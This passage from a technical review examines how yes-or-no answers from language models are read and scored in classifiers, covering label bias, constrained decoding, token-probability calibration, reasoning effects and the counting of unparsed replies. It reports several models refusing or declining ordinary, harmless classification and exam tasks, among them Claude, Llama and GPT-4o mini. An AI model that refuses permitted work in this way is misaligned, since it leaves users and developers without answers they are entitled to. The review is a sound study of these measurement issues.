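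### The direction depends on the model

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) collected 1.1 million replies about short moral stories in six languages from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. With plain questions, the yes-or-no answers leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. On average, a model judged an act wrong 22 percentage points less often when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. The size of the lean varied a great deal between combinations, so a developer could not use one correction for all of them. *RBCorr* (2026), which proposes a correction for such label biases, also found a moderate lean towards "no" across its models, generally weaker in larger ones.

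On logic questions, some models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Reasoning was switched off or set as low as each model allowed. The paper measures bias as accuracy on questions whose answer is yes minus accuracy on questions whose answer is no. This bias ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Within the Qwen3 family, it was −0.57 for the 4B model, +0.28 for the 8B model and −0.39 for the 14B model. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no" at −0.25, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "yes" at +0.10.

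Overall accuracy can hide this. Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% by saying yes to nearly everything. Hasan and colleagues therefore also report the lower of two accuracies, one for questions whose correct answer is yes and one for those whose correct answer is no. This score is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and 0.5 for a coin toss. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best scored 0.675. Half of the questions were negated, which adds difficulty, but only 10 models scored above 0.5 even when those questions were left out.

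Accuracy depended heavily on how the question expressed negation. It was 52.3% for questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid" and 33.6% for the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Some of the wrong answers may not be errors of logic, because "Is it not correct that she might come?" can sound like a request for agreement, and a "yes" then means that the statement is correct.

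Huang and colleagues tested that kind of ambiguity by reading each reply twice, once by its opening yes or no and once by the sentence that followed. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The meaning of "yes" also varied between negative wordings in English. After "Don't you think…?" it went with agreement in 99% of cases, but after "Do you not agree…?" or "Do you not oppose…?" it meant "I agree" or "I oppose" in only 22%. A one-word reply leaves out the sentence that would show which meaning applies, so a filter's question is safer without a "not".

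When the researchers averaged over two opposite plain wordings, the models ranked the stories similarly whether they answered with a word, a letter or a free sentence. This kind of lean toward yes or no mostly shifts the threshold at which a model says yes, which changes a classifier's operating point.

### Whether strict formats make models less able

Another complaint is that strict formats make models worse at the task itself. Requiring a one-word answer changes up to three things: the prompt gains an instruction about form, the model may lose the chance to reason before it answers, and the software may use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. Early experiments often changed several of these at once.

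*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made the complaint widely known. Using models of the time such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, Tam and colleagues compared free text with structured formats, mainly JSON, which arranges text in named fields. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on arithmetic and letter puzzles. On classification tasks, JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, did as well as free text or better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, improved markedly at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses. The researchers suggested that restricting the possible answers left less room for mistakes in choosing one.

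Some of the losses had causes other than the format itself. On one puzzle, every reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before reasoning. On grade-school arithmetic, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when told only to use JSON and 23.4% when given the exact fields to fill in. The paper reports that 60% of that model's JSON replies on this task could not be parsed, so malformed text, rather than bad arithmetic, probably caused much of the drop.

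*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by running identical prompts with and without constrained decoding. In six models with downloadable weights, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could reason freely first, or answer in plain text and reformat the answer in a second call. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost no accuracy on average from the request alone, but enforcing XML, another structured format, cut GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition mathematics by 59 points.

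*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that field names, like the prompt's main text, can work as instructions. Naming a field "violation" rather than "acceptable" may therefore change the question the model is answering.

### A proof that constrained decoding does no harm

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that blocking tokens cannot lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the constraint, and the constraint must allow the correct answer $y^*$. Blocking removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. For an answer of one token, let $Z$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens. Then

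$$P_{\text{constrained}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z} \geq P(y^*)$$

because $Z$ is at most 1. For longer answers, $Z$ is the product of these totals along the correct answer, which is also at most 1.

Suppose the correct answer is yes, and a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.20 and other openings 0.50. If only the two labels are allowed, "Yes" rises to 0.60 and "No" to 0.40. The chance of a correct answer doubles, as the theorem guarantees, but so does the chance of a wrong one. Either way, 60% of the model's verdicts are right and the answer-token score is 0.60. The whole gain comes from counting unreadable replies as errors. If the system would have passed those replies to a human moderator, turning them into verdicts could make the system worse.

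The requirement of an identical format is also easy to break. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.50, "Yes" 0.05 and "No" 0.45, where yes is again the correct answer. A parser that ignores capitals would accept 55% of sampled replies as correct. If the constraint allows only the capitalised words, "Yes" gets 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%, and "No" gets 90%. The developer's accuracy therefore falls from 55% to 10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, under which the lower-case "yes" would count as wrong even without the constraint. Allowing every spelling that the parser accepts fixes the problem.

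The theorem also does not cover a comparison between a model that reasons first and one that must start with the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues say the effect of constraining the reasoning is indeterminate in general. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) deals with this by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer.

The experiments in Nguyen and colleagues' paper agree with the proof. On a letter puzzle, with the reasoning held fixed, constraints raised accuracy for all six models in the main comparison. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, rose from 60.7% to 66.1%. The most consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers, such as strings of the wrong length. A yes-or-no constraint similarly rules out impossible answers, but the paper's main tasks were puzzles and mathematics, not classification.

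Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, a separate project from *The Format Tax*, found an apparent counterexample. Small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten software tools or answer "None" if none fit. Lee ran each prompt three ways: with room to explain (free generation), with a stop after the first line, and with that stop plus a constraint that allowed only the tool names and "None". For the 0.6B model in English, the stop lowered accuracy on the "None" items by 6.0 percentage points, and adding the constraint lowered it by another 23.5. In Korean, the stop lowered accuracy by 20.0 points and the constraint raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the first and third conditions would have shown almost no effect. On items that did need a tool, accuracy rose in every comparison with free generation.

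The scoring probably explains the loss in English, which seems to contradict the theorem because "None" was always an allowed answer. The scoring accepted any reply that mentioned "None" before a tool name, so an unconstrained model could open with other words and still get credit. The constraint made the model start with a tool name or "None", so the expected format differed between the two conditions. Of the 698 "None" answers that the constraint corrected, 545 had been unreadable before, so Lee concluded that it repairs output without improving judgment. Lee's constraint kept "None" available, but one that allows only yes and no has no such option and also hides any refusal the model would otherwise have written.

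## Measurements of the probabilities behind the answer word

A model that may write only yes or no always gives a verdict, and its answer-token score is always between 0 and 1. The score is useful only if it favours the answer the model would give in its own words and is higher when that answer is likely to be right. Researchers have measured both properties, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where the labels are letters instead of yes and no but the arithmetic is the same.

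### Calibration before and after chat training

Much of the case for trusting token probabilities comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Replacing an option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. They also had a 52-billion-parameter model answer questions and then judge whether its own answers were true. The probability it gave to "True" is much like an answer-token score, and keeping only the answers that scored above 0.5 raised accuracy.

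Learning to predict text pushes a model towards calibration, and chat training can push it away again. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and the right answer to 70% of them is yes. Next-token training penalises the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and the penalty is smallest when it says yes with probability 0.7. Now suppose that training instead rewards it with one point for each right answer. If it says yes with probability $p$, its expected reward is

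$$0.7p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, so the training pushes the model to say yes every time. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the objectives used in reinforcement learning are not proper scoring rules.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training on human feedback, and found that the training generally made its token probabilities less well calibrated. The paper's better-known figures for commercial models, such as ChatGPT's calibration error of 0.140 on trivia questions and 0.451 on questions that invite common misconceptions, are weaker evidence about token probabilities. Many services didn't return those probabilities at the time, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted how often the most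 common answer came up. The figures therefore show how well agreement between samples, measured in steps of 0.1, was calibrated on questions with free-form answers.

Newer models can put almost all of their probability on a single first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on grade-school mathematics problems. The twentieth most likely token got 0.0000003. The base version spread its probability more widely. When the researchers forced the chat version to start with one of its less likely tokens, it solved almost as many problems, so a first token's probability was a poor guide to whether it would lead to a right answer. These tokens began worked solutions, not verdicts, but a verdict in the same position comes from a model with the same tendency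 to concentrate its probability.

After chat training, the probabilities still carry information about which answers are right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B on multiple-choice questions, without reasoning. The probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. The questions were hard, and the models answered between 29% and 65% of them correctly. Kumaran had recalibrated the probabilities with temperature scaling, so the result shows that they rank answers usefully but not that the raw probabilities are calibrated. This AUROC also differs from a filter's, which measures how well scores separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

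### When the first token and the full reply disagree

All of this assumes that the probabilities reflect the answer the model would actually give. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested that assumption on six chat models. They compared the option letter with the highest probability at the first token with the choice the model made in its full reply. To identify that choice, they trained a separate classifier, which agreed with human labels 99% of the time, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

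*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added Google's Gemma 7B. The table combines the two papers' results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each. The models were told to answer with a single letter.

| Model | Replies that differ from the first-token choice | Accuracy of the reply | Accuracy of the first-token choice |
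|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

Gemma's first token alone would make it look barely better than guessing, which gives 25% accuracy. The two readings can also disagree when their accuracies are similar. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, but about one answer in seven is different.

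Refusals explain part of the mismatch. On 414 survey questions about public issues, Llama 2 7B had a mismatch rate of up to 66.2% and refused to answer up to about half of the questions. It also refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" category. The first-token method still picked a letter each time, because some letter always has the highest probability, even when the reply declines the question.

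The prompt could also make the first token disagree with the full reply. One prompt included a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C". With that prompt, the first-token method gave C as Llama 2 70B's choice about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt just told the model to start with a letter. The choices in the model's full replies were spread much more evenly. When the researchers shuffled the options, the full replies of five of the six models changed less than their first-token choices.

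These rates were measured on models from 2023 and early 2024, several of them small, and they fell steeply with size in the Llama family. They shouldn't be used as estimates for a current model. The two readings can still disagree in any model that can start its reply with something other than a label. They must agree if the most probable token is a label and the software writes that token and then stops.

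### How the reading goes wrong

Yes-or-no scores are often wrong because the code misses some spellings of the answer. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.02, "yes" 0.58, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.10. Code that reads only the capitalised words computes 0.02 / 0.32, a score of 0.06. Adding up both spellings gives 0.60. The code has turned a fairly uncertain yes into a confident no, with no error message. A leading space causes the same kind of error, because it may belong to the prompt or to the answer token, and the code must read the probabilities of different tokens in each case. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two ways of splitting the text.

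*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, adds up the probabilities of the yes-like tokens and of the no-like tokens separately before taking the ratio. It also plots the total probability of the two groups, which the ratio leaves out. More studies could make this check, since it takes little extra work.

That total probability mass can depend on a single line of the prompt. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) varied the instruction at the end of multiple-choice prompts, using 64 items for each model. Deleting the command to answer with a letter multiplied the median mass by $3.7 \times 10^{14}$ in one Qwen3 model and by $7.3 \times 10^{7}$ in another. In SmolLM2 it rose by a factor of only 1.49, and in Mistral it fell by roughly half.

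The verdict may also come after the token that the code reads. In *Look at the Text*, Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter was the third token. Wang and colleagues therefore read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The resulting choices were slightly more robust to prompt changes, but still less robust than the choices in the full replies. Reading a fixed position works only if every reply has the same opening, so it's safer to find the verdict in the finished text and read the probabilities there.

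The first token can match an answer label without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is the word "A" but the answer is C. The same problem can occur with yes-or-no questions if a reply starts with "No problem, let me check", where "No" is not the answer.

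#### When a label is missing from the top 20

Some services return only the most probable tokens at each position, usually 20 at most. This is often enough. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, found the answer letters consistently among GPT-4o's top 20. But one label can be missing when the other is much more probable, and the developer then has to decide what value to use for it in the formula.

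Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, used GPT-4o-mini to mark texts for moral themes such as fairness and loyalty, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. If both digits were among the 20 most likely tokens, they rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. For example, log probabilities of −0.36 for "1" and −1.20 for "0" correspond to raw probabilities of 0.697 and 0.301, which give a score of 0.70. If the opposite digit was missing, they assigned a probability of 1.0 to the digit the model had written.

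A missing token has a small probability, but not zero. It can't be more probable than the token in twentieth place, so the list still gives a limit. If the chosen label has probability $p_c$ and the twentieth token has $p_{20}$, the score for the missing label lies between

$$0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_{20}}{p_c + p_{20}}$$

If "no" has a probability of 0.90 and the twentieth token has 0.0004, the true score for a "yes" missing from the top twenty is at most 0.00044. Rounding that score to zero hardly changes a Brier score, but it makes the logarithmic score infinite if even one such item is positive. Rounding also gives every item with a missing label a score of exactly 0 or 1, so the scores for these items contain no more information than the yes-or-no verdicts.

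The error is larger when the model is most likely to begin its reply with something other than yes or no. Suppose the most likely first token is "I", "No" has a probability of only 0.004, and "Yes" is missing from the list, where the last token has a probability of 0.0005. The true score for yes could be as high as 0.0005 / (0.004 + 0.0005), or 0.11, but code that treats a missing label as impossible would report zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this case because they apply their rule only to a digit that the model has written.

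The paper's worked example contains a mistake. In it, the model marks a text 0 for fairness, and the digit 1 is missing from the list. The paper's formula then gives label 1 a probability of 1 − 1.0 = 0, but the example gives 1.0. Code written from the example would score the surest negatives as the surest positives. The reported AUROCs, which range from 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of tests, suggest that the researchers' own code followed the formula.

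Other services returned no usable probabilities. According to *MORABLES*, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in its tests offered no log probabilities. When Chen and colleagues tried DeepSeek's V3 model, the company's service returned a log probability of −9999 for every candidate token. The exponential of that number rounds to zero on a computer, and their scores all came out as exactly 0 or 1. They used GPT-4o-mini wherever they needed real probabilities. A developer should therefore check the raw values before trusting a batch of scores that are all exactly 0 or 1.

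### Rival labels far down the list

Scores can saturate, meaning they are almost always close to 0 or 1, even when the probabilities are read correctly. Xu (2026) found this in *Cherry-pick Override*, which studies models that judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. Xu wanted to know why the models so often picked "supports" or "refutes" when the evidence pointed both ways, and whether "conflicting" had been almost as probable.

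Xu first had the model give its verdict as one of four letters. The three letters it didn't choose had log probabilities between −24 and −30. The tokens closest in probability to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, so the list of likely tokens mostly showed different ways to continue the reply and revealed little about the choice between verdicts. The chosen letter also wasn't always the first token.

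A log probability of −24 is a probability of about 4 in 100 billion, and −30 is about 400 times smaller. If the chosen letter has nearly all the remaining probability, the score rounds to 1.000 in both cases. Keeping the difference between the log probabilities instead of the rounded score would preserve the order of the items. But at probabilities this low, the order may depend more on how likely a letter is to appear at that point in a text than on the evidence for the claim.

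### Scores after written reasoning

Xu's second attempt used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the normal prompt, in which the model fills in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. This time, the alternatives at the start of the verdict field were the other verdict words. Over 279 replies, the median probability of the verdict the model wrote was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of the replies, the model chose a direction although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable candidates in any of those 57.

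At least 20% of the verdicts were wrong by the dataset's labels, while the average confidence was practically 100%, so the calibration error is at least 0.20. Over half of Xu's sample consists of mixed evidence, which raises the error rate, and Xu did not complete a planned human check of the labels. Neither explains why the least certain of 279 verdicts had a probability of 0.99998.

Xu's explanation is that the model had already reached its conclusion in the reasoning field and only copied it into the verdict. The missing label doesn't show that the model overlooked the conflict. In another condition, the same model first listed the evidence for and against each claim. It then took a side on a conflicting claim 58 times, and in 27 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side.

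The effect follows from what the probability is conditioned on. Let $x$ be the prompt and $r$ one particular chain of reasoning. The overall chance that the model ends up saying yes is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r)$$

The token probability after a single run gives only the last factor, which is the probability of the answer word given the chain the model happened to write. If seven chains in ten conclude yes and three conclude no, the model is 70% likely to say yes, but each run would end with a score for yes near 1 or near 0. Asking the same question several times and counting the answers would give an estimate of the 70%.

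#### Token probability against agreement

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared the two measures in models that answer questions about images. They ran the same models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and also tested a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that its developers had trained to reason. They measured agreement by drawing ten answers to each question and taking the share that matched the most common one.

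Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how well a confidence score identifies wrong answers. The evaluator discards the least confident answers first and watches how quickly the error rate falls. Perfect ordering gives 1, random ordering gives 0, and a negative value is worse than random. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, with the probability of the written answer as the token measure:

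| Task | Token, no reasoning | Token, prompted reasoning | Token, trained reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, prompted reasoning | Agreement, trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Expert exams (MMMU-Pro) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
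| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Without reasoning, token probability was the better guide on all four tasks and needed only one run, but reasoning reversed this. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3% with the reasoning-trained model, but its token probabilities became almost useless for finding the remaining errors. Token probability also lost much of its value under prompted reasoning on the exam questions, which are the closest to one-word verdicts because the answer is an option letter.

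Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B and the larger Qwen3-VL 32B showed the same trends. But agreement didn't improve on every dataset. On pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, agreement's ability to find errors fell by about half. Welch and colleagues call agreement reliable across all their datasets, which seems too generous for pet breeds.

Several checks support the idea that the model copies its answer from its reasoning. Token confidence rose whether the final answer was right or wrong. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length alone can't explain the rise. Confidence was higher the more often the answer appeared in the reasoning, even among wrong answers.

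They then tested this on 3,900 general-knowledge answers. Wherever the final answer appeared in the reasoning, they replaced it with a mask and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The answers stayed fixed, so accuracy could not change, but the rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On mathematics, the random masks did considerable damage, which makes the test harder to interpret there.

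The effect can be even stronger in text-only models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights, prompt and grading fixed. At the 8-billion-parameter size, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with it on. A threshold chosen in one mode would therefore accept the wrong items in the other, so a developer who switches on reasoning has to test the score again.

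Evidence on whether more reasoning steadily worsens calibration comes mainly from confidence that models state in words, which may behave differently from token probability. Mei and colleagues found that four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that longer reasoning increased their overconfidence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue for the same pattern in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, but their measurements don't support it. In Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every level of reasoning. These results can't both describe the same answers, because expected calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and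 accuracy. The study also used only 47 questions, so it is weak evidence either way.

#### A fresh question and its limits

Welch and colleagues also asked the model afterwards, "Is the above answer correct?", and calculated an answer-token score from its yes or no. This score didn't show the same systematic rise in confidence. With prompted reasoning, its rejection ratio improved from 0.473 to 0.557 on mathematics but dropped from 0.709 to 0.314 on pet breeds. The method requires one short extra call instead of ten full answers, but its results varied too much between tasks to use it without testing it first.

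Agreement has a different weakness because a model can make the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the answers with at least 80% agreement, 48% were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than its smaller version, but its consistency was a worse guide to which answers were right.

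Yes-or-no questions make such errors harder to notice. When a question has many possible answers, a model may give a different wrong answer each time, and the disagreement is a warning. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong answers to the same question always agree.

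## Refusals and other answers that cannot be read as yes or no

The rule for counting unparsed answers affects a filter's measured accuracy and can even change which of two models looks better.

### Why a reply has no usable verdict

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) described short social scenes to 21 models. In each scene one person either helped or refused to help another, and the model had to give its opinion of that person in one word, "good" or "bad". This is a yes-or-no question with different labels. The researchers' parser checked the first paragraph of each reply and accepted the reply if that paragraph contained only one of the two words. It scored "neutral" as halfway between them and rejected everything else. It rejected many replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B.

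Claude often refused. One reply began "I cannot provide a judgment of 'good' or 'bad'" and cited a lack of information. Pires and colleagues attribute such replies to the model's ethical guidelines, but the stated reason is also fair, since the prompt contained only a few sentences about the person. Phi-4 hedged. In one reply, it wrote that the assessment "depends on various ethical perspectives and personal values" and then listed considerations. Most of Llama 2 13B's rejected replies did contain an answer. In the published example, it called a man named Wei "bad" for not helping but then mentioned the qualities of a good person, so the parser found both labels.

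Gemma 2 27B had fewer failures. Sometimes it returned nothing. In one reply it wrote "and nothing else." on the first line and "bad" on the next. The parser stopped too early and missed the answer.

A reply can follow the required format and still contain no answer. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, gave models questions from Japanese medical licensing exams after removing the images the questions referred to. GPT-5 sometimes returned a valid JSON record with an empty answer list and an explanation that it could not answer without the figure. A reply can also contradict itself. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had small models sort threats to 5G phone networks into six standard categories. A reply might describe a threat as spoofing but then name tampering as the category. The researchers counted such replies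 as invalid because they could not rely on either answer.

The two remaining causes, truncation and provider filters, have little to do with how the model words its answer. Truncation happens when a reply reaches its length limit before the verdict, and it mostly affects models that reason at length first. A provider filter is separate software, run by the company that hosts the model, that blocks a request or a reply. The user may see only a stock apology and can't always tell whether it came from the filter or the model.

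Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, tried to find the source of such apologies. They asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether memes were hateful, and it refused 144 of 497. They then sent each of those images alone, with a request to analyse it, and the model refused half of them again. They concluded that one filter had blocked the images refused twice and that another had blocked the text of the other half. The test doesn't establish this, because a model that had learned to refuse would behave the same way without any filter. The second request also left out the question about hatefulness, so the task itself may have triggered some of the first refusals.

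### How often it happens

On harmless tasks, current models nearly always give an answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and ran each task six times. Of the 58,752 runs, 5,823 failed, 95% of them because the answer was wrong. The other failures were refusals (3%), truncated replies (2%) and five software errors, so fewer than one run in 200 ended without an answer.

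That count includes a refusal only if the provider's safety system blocked the reply. If the model itself declined to commit to an answer, the run counted as wrong. A judge model put about 4% of the wrong answers, or roughly 220 runs, in this group. Adding them to the 271 runs without an answer raises the total to about 0.8% of all runs.

Every refusal came from an Anthropic model, with the highest rates in Claude Fable 5.1 (1.9% of runs) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1.6%). Claude Haiku 5.5, which reasoned at great length, reached its output limit in 2.0% of runs. These failures have a larger effect on the study's main score because it requires 16 successes in a row on four related tasks. Counting every non-answer as correct would raise Fable 5.1's score from 49.7% to 54.7%, the largest change for any model, and would leave the scores of half the models unchanged.

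The tasks were harmless and the models could answer in their own words, so these rates are weak evidence about how a moderation filter would behave. GPT-4o mini refused 29% of the memes, and the software could not parse another ten replies. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, for example how they would feel about renting a room to such a person. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 of 120 such prompts, and 91 of 120 in a second set that asked what action to take. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of the same prompts. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

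Some models also decline to answer when information is missing. When Xun and colleagues removed the images from 2,579 exam questions, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of them and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, while most other models almost always chose an option. Developers therefore have to measure the rate of unparsed answers for their own model and task rather than take it from a published benchmark.

### Rules for counting

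Many researchers drop replies they cannot parse and score only the rest. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame people in short stories deserved, and left invalid replies out of the accuracy figures. For a second measure, which compared how models and humans ranked the people in a story, they dropped any story with an invalid reply. Pires and colleagues also averaged only the valid answers. Kelly and colleagues instead marked every non-answer as wrong, because they felt that models should not refuse harmless basic tasks.

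Leaving invalid replies out of the score can make a model that often fails to answer look better than it is. Pourhanifeh and colleagues scored their models with F1, which combines precision and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). The highest F1 in the single-run tests was 75%, from a 1-billion-parameter model adapted to telecommunications, but that score came from only two of the six threats because the model's output was invalid for the other four. The researchers reported the invalid rate separately and also multiplied F1 by the share of valid outputs, which cut that model's score to 25%. The best model after this penalty was Llama 3.1 8B, with 68.75% and no invalid outputs. The penalty stops a model from ranking first on the basis of a few valid answers, but it treats all invalid outputs the same, whichever class the item belonged to.

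The choice of rule can reverse a comparison. To find out how much the images helped, Xun and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy without images from its accuracy with them. The results, in percentage points, depend on how the refusals count:

| Rule for refusals | Gain for GPT-5 | Gain for GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Dropped | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Replaced by the accuracy of forced guesses | 20.1 | 18.1 |

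The images helped GPT-5 mini slightly more than GPT-5 if refusals count as wrong, but less under the other two rules. The paper uses the first rule for its main results, as it does for the other models.

Researchers can also assign unparsed replies to one of the classes. Selvanayagam and Kurti appear to have counted refusals as "hateful" in part of their results. Their table of right and wrong verdicts under the heading "Excluding Refusals" adds up to 487 memes, but only 343 remain once refusals are excluded. They also describe refusals on harmless memes as false positives. If all 144 refusals are in the "hateful" column, they make up two-thirds of its 217 entries, so the table mostly measures how often the model refused. The model itself would have called only 73 memes hateful.

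### A worked example

Take another made-up batch of 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. The filter gives no readable verdict on 50 messages, and 30 of those are harmful. Of the other 70 harmful messages it catches 60, and of the other 880 harmless ones it flags 18. The table shows the results under each rule:

| Unparsed replies | Recall | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
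| Dropped | 0.857 | 2.0% | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Read as no | 0.600 | 2.0% | 0.769 | 0.942 |
| Read as yes | 0.900 | 4.2% | 0.703 | 0.952 |
| All marked wrong | 0.600 | 4.2% | 0.612 | 0.922 |
| All marked right | 0.900 | 2.0% | 0.833 | 0.972 |

Depending on how the unparsed replies are counted, accuracy ranges only from 0.922 to 0.972, because they make up 5% of all replies, but recall ranges from 0.60 to 0.90, because they make up 30% of the replies to harmful messages. Dropping them gives an accuracy very close to the best case and can make the worse filter look better. This filter caught 60 of the 100 harmful messages, but its recall is 0.857 when the 30 unparsed replies are dropped. A rival that answered every message and caught 80 of the 100 would have a lower recall of 0.80.

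A test of a deployed filter should treat unreadable answers the same way the deployed code does. If the code lets through messages whose answers it can't parse, recall is 0.60. If it blocks them, as NVIDIA's filter does with empty replies, recall is 0.90, but the filter also blocks 20 more harmless messages.

The code could also send the 50 messages to a human moderator. In this batch that would be a good use of the moderator's time, because 60% of the 50 are harmful, compared with 77% of the messages marked yes and 1.1% of those marked no. The lack of a verdict is evidence about the message, and the code can treat it as a third output with its own probability that the message is harmful.

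### Which replies go missing

Dropping replies can bias the results, depending on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Replies are missing completely at random if every reply has the same chance of disappearing, for example through a network fault. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on something the evaluator has recorded, such as the length of the message. The missing replies then resemble the others for messages of the same length, and reweighting can correct the figures. Replies are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the answer itself after accounting for all the recorded information.

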